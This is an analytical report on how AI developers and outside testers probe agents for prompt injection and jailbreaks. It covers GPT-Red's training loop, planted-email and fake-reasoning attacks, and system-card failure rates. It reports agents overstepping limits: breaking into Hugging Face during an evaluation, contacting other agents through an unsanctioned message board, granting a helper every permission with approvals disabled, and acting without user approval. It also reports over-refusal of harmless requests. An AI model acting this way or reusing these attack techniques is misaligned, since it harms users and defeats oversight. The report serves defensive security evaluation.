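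In OpenAI's published example, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI says the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. The company used the attacks to train a new version of the agent and strengthen the safeguards around it. The post shows that the method finds real weaknesses, but it gives no success rates and so doesn't show how many weaknesses remained after the update.

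GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends the method to many more kinds of task. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, the accompanying paper, describe training the attacker and a group of defending models together. A round of training goes roughly as follows:

1. The training software selects a task, a defending model, a place for the attack and a harmful goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
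2. The attacker sees limited information, typically the user's latest message and the original content of the file or tool result that it may change. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises.
3. Automatic checks reject a final attack that goes beyond what the scenario allows, and the attacker earns nothing for it.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches the harmful goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes the user's task.
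5. Training updates both models.

Each scenario therefore states what the attacker controls and what counts as success. Without the limits in step 3, the attacker could earn rewards by rewriting the user's request or the format of a search tool, which an outsider planting text on a web page could not do. If the defender were rewarded just for resisting attacks, it could learn to abandon any task that involved outside content.

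Training against several defenders also keeps the attacker from settling on a narrow class of attacks, as it often did in early experiments with a single defender. In a run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues say that training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage for a recent production model. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from the models it releases.

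### How fair was the comparison with people?

OpenAI tested GPT-Red in an internal replica of Gray Swan's competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's post, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%.

The 13% can't be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded in the original competition. The benchmark includes 109 human attacks that beat GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any one scenario, so people must have succeeded in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or about 32%. The true share was probably higher, because GPT-5.1 was included only in the second of the two main rounds and wasn't tested on every scenario.

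The figure is more likely the average success rate of finished human attacks. The paper calls the measure an average attack success rate, not a share of scenarios, and says OpenAI removed the human-written attack from each environment and had a model write a new one. If that reading is right, the paper compares attacks that people had already written, some perhaps for other models, with a program that could test and revise its attack on the target.

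The paper's other results suggest that this access matters a lot. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without trying it first, and considerably better when it could query the target. GPT-Red did better still under the same conditions, so its training evidently helped, but that training explains only part of the gap between 13% and 84%. A fairer test would give people and GPT-Red the same target, scenarios and number of tries, then count the scenarios each broke. It would also report the cost, since a company has to decide whether to spend more on testers or on computing power.

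People can do very well with enough time and incentive. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against published defences, and in one test human red teamers succeeded in every scenario while the static attack succeeded in none. Their tests and OpenAI's used different targets and rules, so the results cannot be used to rank people against GPT-Red, but they show how much a human score depends on the conditions.

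GPT-Red and the participants also both worked within scenarios that somebody else had designed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, and that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The replica therefore leaves out scenario design, where people probably have the largest advantage.

In one case, human testers and GPT-Red found much the same attack. An early version of GPT-Red learned to write text resembling the target's own reasoning, which the target then treated as its own. OpenAI calls this a novel class of attack but notes that other researchers found it at about the same time. In Gray Swan's competition, attempts that used fake reasoning succeeded 4.3% of the time, the highest rate among the 27 strategies the researchers identified. It is unclear who found the attack first, but developers should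 assume that outsiders can find the same attacks as an internal attacker.

### From a simulation to a working vending machine

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an agent that ran a vending machine business in its office. Andon Labs, which built the agent, had connected it to Slack, where it talked to customers, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and access to a close simulation. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. After practising in the simulation, it achieved all three against the working agent.

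This is stronger evidence than another simulated benchmark because the attack carried over to a system with real stock and orders. But it involves only one agent, and an outsider would probably not have had such an accurate simulation to practise on. The successful attack made a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Ordinary software that verified the sender before allowing a price change could have blocked such attacks, even if the model treated the message as genuine. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and said new safeguards were in testing.

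In a separate test, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 attacked a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red continued to find successful attacks. The size of GPT-Red's advantage is uncertain because the test had only ten scenarios and three runs for each attacker.

### The effect on later models

OpenAI trained GPT-Red to make its own models harder to attack. It used earlier versions of the attacker to train several models (since GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the post) and the finished version to train GPT-5.6. The published results for GPT-5.6 vary greatly from test to test.

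| Test of GPT-5.6 | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Direct prompt injections that imitate the model's reasoning | 4.1% (GPT-5.1: 94.8%) |
| GPT-Red in the replica of the competition | Below 4% |
| Indirect injection tests held out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The last row comes from attacks and tasks that OpenAI kept out of GPT-5.6's training, including GPT-Red's most effective attacks and all its attacks on coding agents. Some of the failures are due to grading errors and ambiguous tasks, but these results are still a better guide than the 0.05% in the first row to how the model might handle an unfamiliar, well-made attack.

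Even at an average success rate of 0.05%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries per scenario could succeed in up to 39% of scenarios. OpenAI's tests left out safeguards outside the model that would make real attacks harder.

GPT-Red was used in both the training and much of the testing, so GPT-5.6 may be better prepared for GPT-Red's style of attack than for another attacker's. The human attacks from the competition are an outside check, and the only recorded success against GPT-5.6 turned out to be a grading mistake. But those attacks were months old and aimed at earlier models. A new group of people attacking GPT-5.6 directly would be a stronger check.

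It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because successive production models differ in many ways. Smaller experiments by Wallace and colleagues isolate the effect better. Defenders trained against an attacker that was still being trained itself became more robust, and did so faster, than defenders trained against a fixed attacker. This supports the method, though the experiments covered only direct prompt injection.

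### Conversations and images

According to the paper, GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, on images and on jailbreaks generally, and OpenAI plans to expand all three. Its training did include jailbreaks in which it could steer a conversation over several turns, and image attacks in which it altered part of a web page or a scanned document. SiliconANGLE (2026), in a report that repeats MIT Technology Review's quotes from two of GPT-Red's creators, goes further and calls it weak at multi-turn attacks and limited against images. The paper's main results concern prompt injection and don't show how large the weakness is.

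The training scenarios for indirect injection also let the attacker change only one tool result or a small set of unprivileged files, and the defender works alone rather than in a team of agents. In the three-agent example, GPT-Red might be excellent at testing how the research agent reads web pages, but its published results give little evidence about whether planted text would survive a summary, a shared note and a second agent. A developer that relies on such an attacker still needs people or purpose-built tests for the longer routes.

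### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training models on a larger collection of discovered attacks produces a stronger defence. The researchers used two published automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each of which attacked two small models across 560 simulated scenarios. They then trained the models on the successful attacks and tested them on 40 scenarios from AgentDojo with three attack methods not used in the training. Two of these methods were adaptive and could make about 250 attempts per scenario.

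Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the practice scenarios and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the most successful of the three test methods succeeded against the trained models. The last column is for a third attacker, which He and colleagues designed themselves.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
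|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct runs | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying correct runs | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Training on PISmith's larger collection gave a weaker defence in three of the four cases. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the test was small. The largest gap, 47.5% against 27.5%, is 19 scenarios against 11. On a simple statistical test that treats the two groups of results as independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 15. The other gaps are one or two scenarios. The researchers also chose the 40 scenarios because simple attacks had succeeded in them against an unprotected model, so the rates apply to known weak spots, not typical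 use.

The Llama results show almost nothing about the effect of collection size, because PISmith collected only 7% more attacks there than RL-Hammer (1,783 against 1,671). The two Qwen results conflict. PIPETTE collected the most attacks on both models, with 8,299 on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama, yet it gave the best defence every time. The experiment shows that a larger collection can come with a worse defence, but not that more attacks make a model easier to hijack. Developers therefore cannot judge a collection by its size.

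He and colleagues think variety explains the difference. Once an automated attacker finds a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it can collect rewards by rewording that technique for every scenario. Both published attackers include measures to encourage variety, but those measures are based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it satisfied them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

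To compare attacks by technique rather than wording, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected its target, then reduced the descriptions to a set of basic techniques. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques each method had found so far explained attacks from a separate collection. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped rising or fell after the early part of its run. PIPETTE, which gives its attacker an extra reward for a success that known techniques do not explain, reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.

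These scores support the view that much of the two older collections is repetitive, but they do not directly count near-duplicates. They depend on a language model's judgement and on how well one outside collection represents other attacks. Variety may not be the only cause of PIPETTE's better results, since the three attackers sampled and collected their attacks differently.

A low attack rate can also hide a loss of usefulness. Training Llama to copy correct runs on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 40.2% to 15.5%, so it may have resisted some attacks only by not finishing the task. PIPETTE's own training method avoids this by also rewarding the agent for checking that each action serves the user's request, and Llama trained with it completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks. Adaptive attackers still broke up to 10% of the 40 scenarios across the three models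 tested this way. Those attackers were small models without instructions tailored to the defence.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* says that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. *AutoPI* (2026) reports variety of technique as a separate result from the success rate, and notes that most earlier automated attackers left it implicit.

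### Counting coverage instead of findings

The number of successful attacks depends on how weak the product is, how long the testers searched and how often they repeated themselves. Suppose one team finds 1,000 successful attacks on the three-agent product, all of which enter through incoming mail and make the mail agent send something. That team has covered one of the eight routes on the map. A team with eight successes, one on each route, has learned much more about where the product needs protection.

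Testers can record each successful attack in a table by its entry point, the agents it passes through, the harmful action and the technique. Empty cells show where nobody has succeeded, and a record of failed attempts shows whether anybody tried. Technique is the hardest to record consistently because the categories overlap, as *AutoPI* observes of two existing lists. A practical alternative is to group attacks by the fix that stops them. If one change to the mail agent blocks 900 of the 1,000 attacks, the team can treat those 900 as a single finding, provided it checks the fix against new variants.

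Testers can also use the Good–Turing estimate to judge whether further searching is worthwhile. The chance that the next success will use a new technique is roughly the number of techniques that have appeared exactly once, divided by the total number of successes. If 1,000 successes include three techniques that each appeared once, that chance is about 0.3%. The estimate assumes that the next attack comes from the same attacker working in the same way. An attacker that only rewords one technique will soon bring the estimate close to zero, even if a different attacker could quickly find another way in. A very low value is therefore a reason to change the attacker or the scenarios, since the product may still have other weaknesses.

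## What developers test and report before release

The public sees most of what human and automated attackers find before a release only as a few percentages in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is useful because it covers long conversations, hostile content and contact between agents together. OpenAI published it on September 3, the day it released the model. A newer model has its own card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, so the Astra results don't describe OpenAI's latest model.

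System cards also change after publication, so anyone quoting a score should give the date of the edition it came from. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September. It corrected a misconfigured health test, expanded on the limitations of the alignment results, and added appendices on two smaller models (GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) and on dots, a product made up of always-on agents that run on Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had added prompt-injection results to the card for the previous generation, GPT-5.6.

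### Jailbreaks without the outer defences

OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that help protect the finished product. One test replays a fixed set of prompts that attacking models, including GPT-Red, wrote to jailbreak GPT models. The table shows the share of prompts for which each model refused to give unsafe help.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
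|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The gap between the first two columns overstates the improvement. The attackers designed these prompts to beat earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly. A successor with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would have scored higher.

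Astra might also have learned to recognise the attackers it met in training. To check this, OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from an attacker that had supplied no training data. The published scores combine the two halves. Astra failed on 8.5% of all the cybersecurity prompts, so even if every failure came from the unfamiliar attacker, it withstood 83% of that attacker's prompts. The same calculation gives almost 95% for high-risk biology. Familiarity with the training attackers therefore can't explain most of Astra's score.

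GPT-6 Luna scored higher than the larger GPT-6 Sol on cybersecurity, but OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

### Passing only if every attempt fails

The other jailbreak test spreads each attack over several turns and uses adaptive attackers that OpenAI derived from internal red-teaming exercises. A grader scores each response by how much it could help someone carry out the harmful request. When n attempts are allowed, the model passes only if it withstands all of them. OpenAI kept these attackers out of Astra's training and says they differ considerably from the ones used in training.

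Because a single failure fails the whole test, this rule can rank models differently than an average would. Suppose one model has a 98% chance of withstanding each attack, whatever the goal. It passes 98% of the time with a budget of one attack, but only about 36% of the time with a budget of 50. A second model withstands every attack on nine goals in ten and fails every attack on the tenth, so it passes 90% of the time with either budget. The second model is much safer against a persistent attacker, even though it looks less safe in a short test.

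Plotting the pass rate against the budget also helps a security team choose a remedy. If the curve falls steeply, repetition is the main danger, and limiting attempts or suspending accounts should help. If the curve is flat but well below 100%, the model leaves some goals unprotected, and an attacker can reach them in one try.

OpenAI published such a curve for Astra, and it shows an improvement over earlier models. The company didn't give the underlying scores in a table. Its description also leaves out how many turns an attempt can last and whether the attacker carries what it learns from one attempt into the next.

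Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI scores long conversations more leniently. Its mental-health tests use simulated users who respond to what the model writes, and the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. A conversation with 19 safe replies and one harmful one would score 95%, but it would count as a failure in the jailbreak test. This makes the average a poor measure of security, though it is useful for measuring typical behaviour.

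### Injected instructions and retired tests

OpenAI uses automated tests based on GPT-Red for prompt injection. Resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23%, evidently GPT-5.6 Sol's score, to 99.79% for Astra. The failure rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. These are averages over all the attackers' queries to the model, so they don't show how many scenarios an attacker could eventually break.

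Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections. OpenAI calls the direct-injection test saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to show further progress. It has also stopped reporting two older injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models saturate them.

Retiring an easy test makes sense if the aim is to measure progress, because near-perfect scores reveal little and can make a product look safer than it is. But developers can still use the test to check whether a new version has become worse. OpenAI replays old jailbreaks for this purpose and found no material regressions in Astra. Developers could do the same with retired injection tests and report only whether the model still passes them.

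The smaller models are considerably weaker against indirect injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports results that OpenAI published in October, in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones. Its 2.87% failure rate on indirect injections is almost 14 times Astra's and not far below that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A company might use Astra as the orchestrator and save money by giving web research to GPT-6 Sol. The weaker model would then be the first to read hostile text, so Astra's score would be the wrong one to rely on.

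### Three failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI also uses an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, the company behind the public injection competition. The benchmark contains 1,810 attacks from competitions in the first half of 2026, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Neither percentage is a share of the 1,810 attacks. For each scenario, the benchmark estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, and then averages those chances across scenarios. OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore include three very different failure rates:

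| Test | Failure rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% | Individual attacks |
| Indirect injections by automated attackers | 3.77% | Individual queries |
| Gray Swan's collected attacks | 27.0% | Scenarios broken within 15 attempts |

All three can be true. The first two differ mainly in where the attack enters. A model can often handle a direct injection by following the higher-ranking instruction. An indirect injection is inside a web page or email that the model has to use, so the model must separate the facts it needs from the instructions it should disregard. The two tests also contain different attacks, which may account for part of the gap.

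Repetition is enough to explain the difference between the second and third figures. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts can't exceed 15 times the average chance of success per attempt. For a 3.77% failure rate, that limit is 57%, which is above 27.0%. For the 0.05% rate on direct injections, the limit is only 0.75%, so anyone who used that rate to estimate the risk to an agent that reads outside content would greatly underestimate it.

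The same calculation gives a different result for Astra. With an average success rate of 0.21% per attempt, fifteen attempts could succeed in at most about 3.2% of scenarios, but Gray Swan's attacks succeeded in 8.5%. Their average success rate per attempt was therefore at least 0.57%, nearly three times the rate in OpenAI's own test. Either Gray Swan's attacks are better suited to Astra's remaining weaknesses or Gray Swan's scenarios are harder for the model. OpenAI says Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so missing safeguards can't explain the difference.

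OpenAI trained Astra with the same general approach it uses in its internal injection tests, so the model may be better prepared for those tests than for other people's attacks. The results fit this explanation: failures fell 18-fold in the internal test but only about threefold in Gray Swan's. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the chance of at least one success over many attempts falls more slowly than the chance per attempt. If an attack's chance of success drops from 50% to 5%, a tenfold improvement, its chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent tries drops only from nearly 100% to 54%.

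The 8.5% rate could be higher for people who attack Astra directly. The attacks in the test were at least several months old when OpenAI published the result, nobody had adapted them to Astra, and the model may have been trained on similar ones.

### A message board nobody asked the agent to use

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Some of the agents had found ways to contact one another. OpenAI then began developing tests of unwanted communication between agents, and the Astra card includes early results.

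In one test, the agent has an ordinary browsing task but no internet connection. It can reach a simulated message board stored in the browser's local cache, though nobody has asked it to use the board. Messages already on the board urge the agent to behave improperly by disclosing private information, promising future favours or approving illicit access.

Both models found the board in at least 97.5% of runs, as OpenAI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, or about three in five of the runs in which it engaged. Astra engaged in 27% and followed the instructions in none. OpenAI built the test to provoke this behaviour and revised it repeatedly, so the figures are a poor guide to how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

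The test used only fixed messages, so the result does not establish that Astra is safe around other agents in general. No other agent was there to reply, offer something useful or try again after being ignored. In effect, the test is an indirect prompt injection that appears to come from another agent. A live agent could adapt its attacks, and the earlier comparisons between static and adaptive attacks give reason to expect a worse result.

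OpenAI also searched the models' written reasoning on difficult hacking problems for speculation about other agents and possible contact with them. Such speculation appeared in 43% of a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, compared with under 4% for Astra. Astra arguably attempted contact in 0.2% of its runs.

The drop from 43% to 4% is less reassuring than the message-board result because it depends on what the models write in their reasoning. According to OpenAI, Astra tends to produce shorter reasoning that more often omits evidence of misbehaviour. Some of the drop may therefore come from Astra writing less about its intentions rather than from a change in them. The message-board test avoids most of this problem because it counts the agent's actions.

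### Attacks that pass through several agents

Each of these injection and message-board tests has only one live target, so none follows an attack from outside content through one agent to a harmful action by another. OpenAI acknowledges a related gap in its communication tests, which don't measure how often agents contact other agents working for the same user in Codex, its coding product. The company had noticed this behaviour in internal testing. An orchestrator and its sub-agents work in a similar arrangement, except that their contact is usually intended.

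In the three-agent example, Astra's injection score is relevant to whether the research agent will follow malicious instructions in a web page and whether the mail agent will follow them in an email. It doesn't indicate whether the orchestrator will accept the research agent's report. The score also counts cases where planted instructions redirect an agent, but an attacker may not need such instructions. For example, a web page could list false bank details for a supplier, and a research agent that ignored every planted instruction might still report them as a finding.

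OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, keeping each earlier conversation fixed while the new model produced the next turn. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. One of Astra's flagged responses involved a different danger in delegation. A user had asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks and merge changes when certain conditions were met. Astra enabled every available action on the helper's chat, source-control and task-system connections, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it to run.

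No attacker was involved, but one who later planted text in something the helper read could have used all those permissions without needing anyone's approval. A test of only Astra's own behaviour during an attack would miss the problem, because the harm would occur in a later run by another agent. Testers can look for it by comparing the permissions an orchestrator gives each sub-agent with those the task needs.

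### What a confirmation rule adds

The card compares OpenAI's models run once without a confirmation policy and once with it. The policy, which users get by default, tells the agent when to stop and ask for approval. OpenAI gave the models computer and browser tasks in simulated workplaces, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. The table shows how often the runs had a harmful outcome.

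| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths and Astra's by a little over a third. It barely changed how often Astra sent out private data. A team that measured the safeguard's benefit on the older model and assumed the same for the newer one would overestimate it. These figures also come from confusing tasks rather than planted attacks, and an attacker would probably try to make a harmful action look like one that needs no approval.

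A written policy that tells the model to ask for permission works only if the model waits for the user to answer. The UK AI Security Institute tested this indirectly by giving Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra often asked the user for permission before certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), in some cases after recognising that they were automated. Software that withholds a payment until the user presses a button would prevent this mistake.

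The task's wording also affected how often Astra attacked targets outside the challenge. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only two of 500 (0.4%) when one added sentence explicitly ruled it out. Testers should therefore keep the wording fixed when they compare two models. Language models simulated every tool, and Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so its behaviour on a real network might differ.

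OpenAI also runs a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation that looks dangerous. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so some harm can happen before it pauses the conversation. One of OpenAI's programming interfaces lets developers send requests without a lasting conversation identifier. The monitor still checks those requests, but it can't join them into one history or pause the conversation automatically. This seriously limits its use against attacks in which each step looks harmless and only the sequence reveals the attack.

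Stricter safeguards also block more legitimate work, which the refusal rate for harmful requests doesn't show. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with about 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Red teaming with different levels of access

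OpenAI's internal red teamers could see Astra's reasoning and the private policies behind its safeguards. They replayed known jailbreaks, tried systematic variations and ran automated searches for new methods. The searches found additional jailbreaks that produced help with developing software exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. One measured portion of this work used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, counting only the computation by the model under attack.

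Four private red-teaming companies also tested Astra. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack, so they had more information than an ordinary user but less than OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI reports that none of them found a jailbreak that met its criteria.

A jailbreak must do more than get a forbidden answer to meet those criteria. OpenAI first checks how much prohibited behaviour the jailbreak unlocks. It then checks how much the jailbreak reduces the model's abilities, because an elaborately disguised request can get the model to answer but make it worse at the task. For cybersecurity, it measures this loss with a benchmark of exploit development. Setting priorities this way is sensible because a jailbreak that produces useless answers does little harm. But the outside result isn't a count of successful attacks, because some attacks may have drawn forbidden answers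 without meeting the criteria.

A report on red teaming should also describe the access that testers had, because access can affect what they find. OpenAI's staff found new jailbreaks, while the four outside companies found none that qualified, and OpenAI says its staff's extra access made discovery easier. Outsiders might still find such jailbreaks with more time or information.

In its threat model for cyberattacks, OpenAI expects some users to combine individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful workflow. Its account of the red teaming mentions sustained interactions but gives no success rate for attacks split across accounts or sessions. Such attacks are difficult to test because the defence depends on recognising that separate requests belong together, and a realistic test needs the company's account-monitoring system as well as its model.

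### Anthropic, Google and outside comparisons

Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 achieved the best result to that date on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. It describes Mythos 5, "and by extension Fable 5", as broadly comparable to two earlier models on agentic safety, with scores between theirs on coding and computer use. Extending Mythos 5's results to Fable 5 can obscure how a product such as Claude Cowork behaves, because Cowork sometimes switches a chat from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

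The software consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reported more specific figures from the same card. In coding tests with 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The consultancy doesn't specify in its summary whether these are shares of attempts or of scenarios. Attempts seem more likely, because a rate of 0.41% of scenarios would require more than 240 scenarios.

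If 0.41% is a share of attempts, attackers could have broken under 1% of scenarios if the successes were all concentrated in a few of them, or about 56% if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Under the second assumption, they would have broken more than 98% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is clearly the more resistant of the two on this test, but a company deciding whether to let it read untrusted code also needs the scenario rate.

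Anthropic reports, based partly on a new benchmark, that the cheaper Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 did. It also found that in Claude Code, its coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably but refused legitimate ones more often. A buyer who uses the model for defensive security work may care more about the refusals of legitimate requests.

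Google DeepMind publishes its full evaluation results and plans for reducing risk in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. The safety report is therefore a better starting point for comparing Google's models with OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because it is more likely to contain the details. The companies' own figures are still hard to compare because they choose different attacks, budgets and safeguards.

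Outside evaluators can run the same test on different developers' models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes results for a Gemini 4 model and two GPT-6.2 models on private collections of single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. The results table lists the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Model | Chemical weapons requests | Biological weapons requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
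| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

These headline rates combine short and long attacks, so they don't show which models are more vulnerable to long ones. They also cover only one attempt, so GPT-6.2 Astra's advantage could grow or shrink with more attempts.

Gray Swan uses a different unit in its public competitions, counting each user message as an attempt. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8%. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) broke at least one model. Counting by message makes gradual attacks look weaker than they are, because someone who succeeds with the tenth message of a conversation has a success rate of 10% by message and 100% by conversation.

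PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests injection attacks on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, another of Google's models. The company has a commercial reason to stress this, because it sells AI security services and advertises the benchmark's high attack success rates. If the claim is right, it shows the limits of a perfect score, because Gemini 4 Carbon would look immune on every other known benchmark but be vulnerable on the first one built around longer and more realistic work.

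### What would stop a release

OpenAI makes releases conditional on safety work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that Astra had to go through before staff could use it internally. In its account of the preparations for Astra, OpenAI says the release also required stronger protections against cyber abuse and unauthorised actions. The company paused a large training run and resumed it on August 28, after new safety and security requirements were in place.

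However, neither the overview nor the card's sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection give an attack success rate at which OpenAI would have withheld the model. OpenAI's published thresholds concern capabilities. Astra was its first broadly released model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The capability level a model reaches determines how strong its safeguards must be. OpenAI's leadership judges whether they are strong enough, after the company's Safety Advisory Group receives an internal report and makes a recommendation.

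OpenAI comes closest to a numerical commitment in its discussion of monitoring. It says it won't accept further decline in its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that their good behaviour carries over to new situations. It doesn't state the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra came to it or whether a later model has crossed it.

There are reasonable arguments against publishing a single pass mark. A developer could train towards the test, and OpenAI withholds some details of its safeguards because they might help attackers. A fixed mark can also become too easy to be useful. If OpenAI had promised a minimum score on the Connectors test, every recent model would probably have met it, and the promise would have been meaningless by the time the company retired the test.

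A more durable rule would specify the kind of attacker, the number of attempts allowed, the safeguards in place and who judges success, and would require new attacks for each release. For example, a developer could commit to not releasing an email agent if outside testers, given 100 attempts per scenario, made it send private data in more than a stated share of new scenarios. Outsiders could check whether the developer kept that commitment without learning how the attacks worked.

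## Tests and disclosures on products in use

After a product's release, customers change the settings, connected accounts and surrounding software that the developer chose. They connect an agent to a real mailbox, turn off confirmations that slow them down, and run it beside programs its developer has never seen. Some attack paths appear only then, so researchers also attack products already in use, or build close approximations from the same parts.

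In the three-agent example, a tester might use a mailbox of a dozen invented emails and a payment account with a low limit, while the finance director's mailbox holds contracts and her payments agent may have no limit. The research agent might also share a browser with another company's extension. Each company tests its own product but has little reason to test the two together.

Few published tests are fully live, because researchers can't simply attack strangers' accounts. OpenAI could attack a working vending machine business because it was in the company's own office. Other researchers keep some parts real and replace the rest, so whether a result applies to another product depends partly on which parts were real.

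### Amazon Bedrock with its protections off

*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attacks on a team of agents built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building and combining agents. The researchers used the real service, but the application was a public Amazon sample that they ran in their own accounts. It has an orchestrator, which Amazon calls a supervisor, and three sub-agents, one each for forecasting energy use, advising on solar panels and reducing peak demand.

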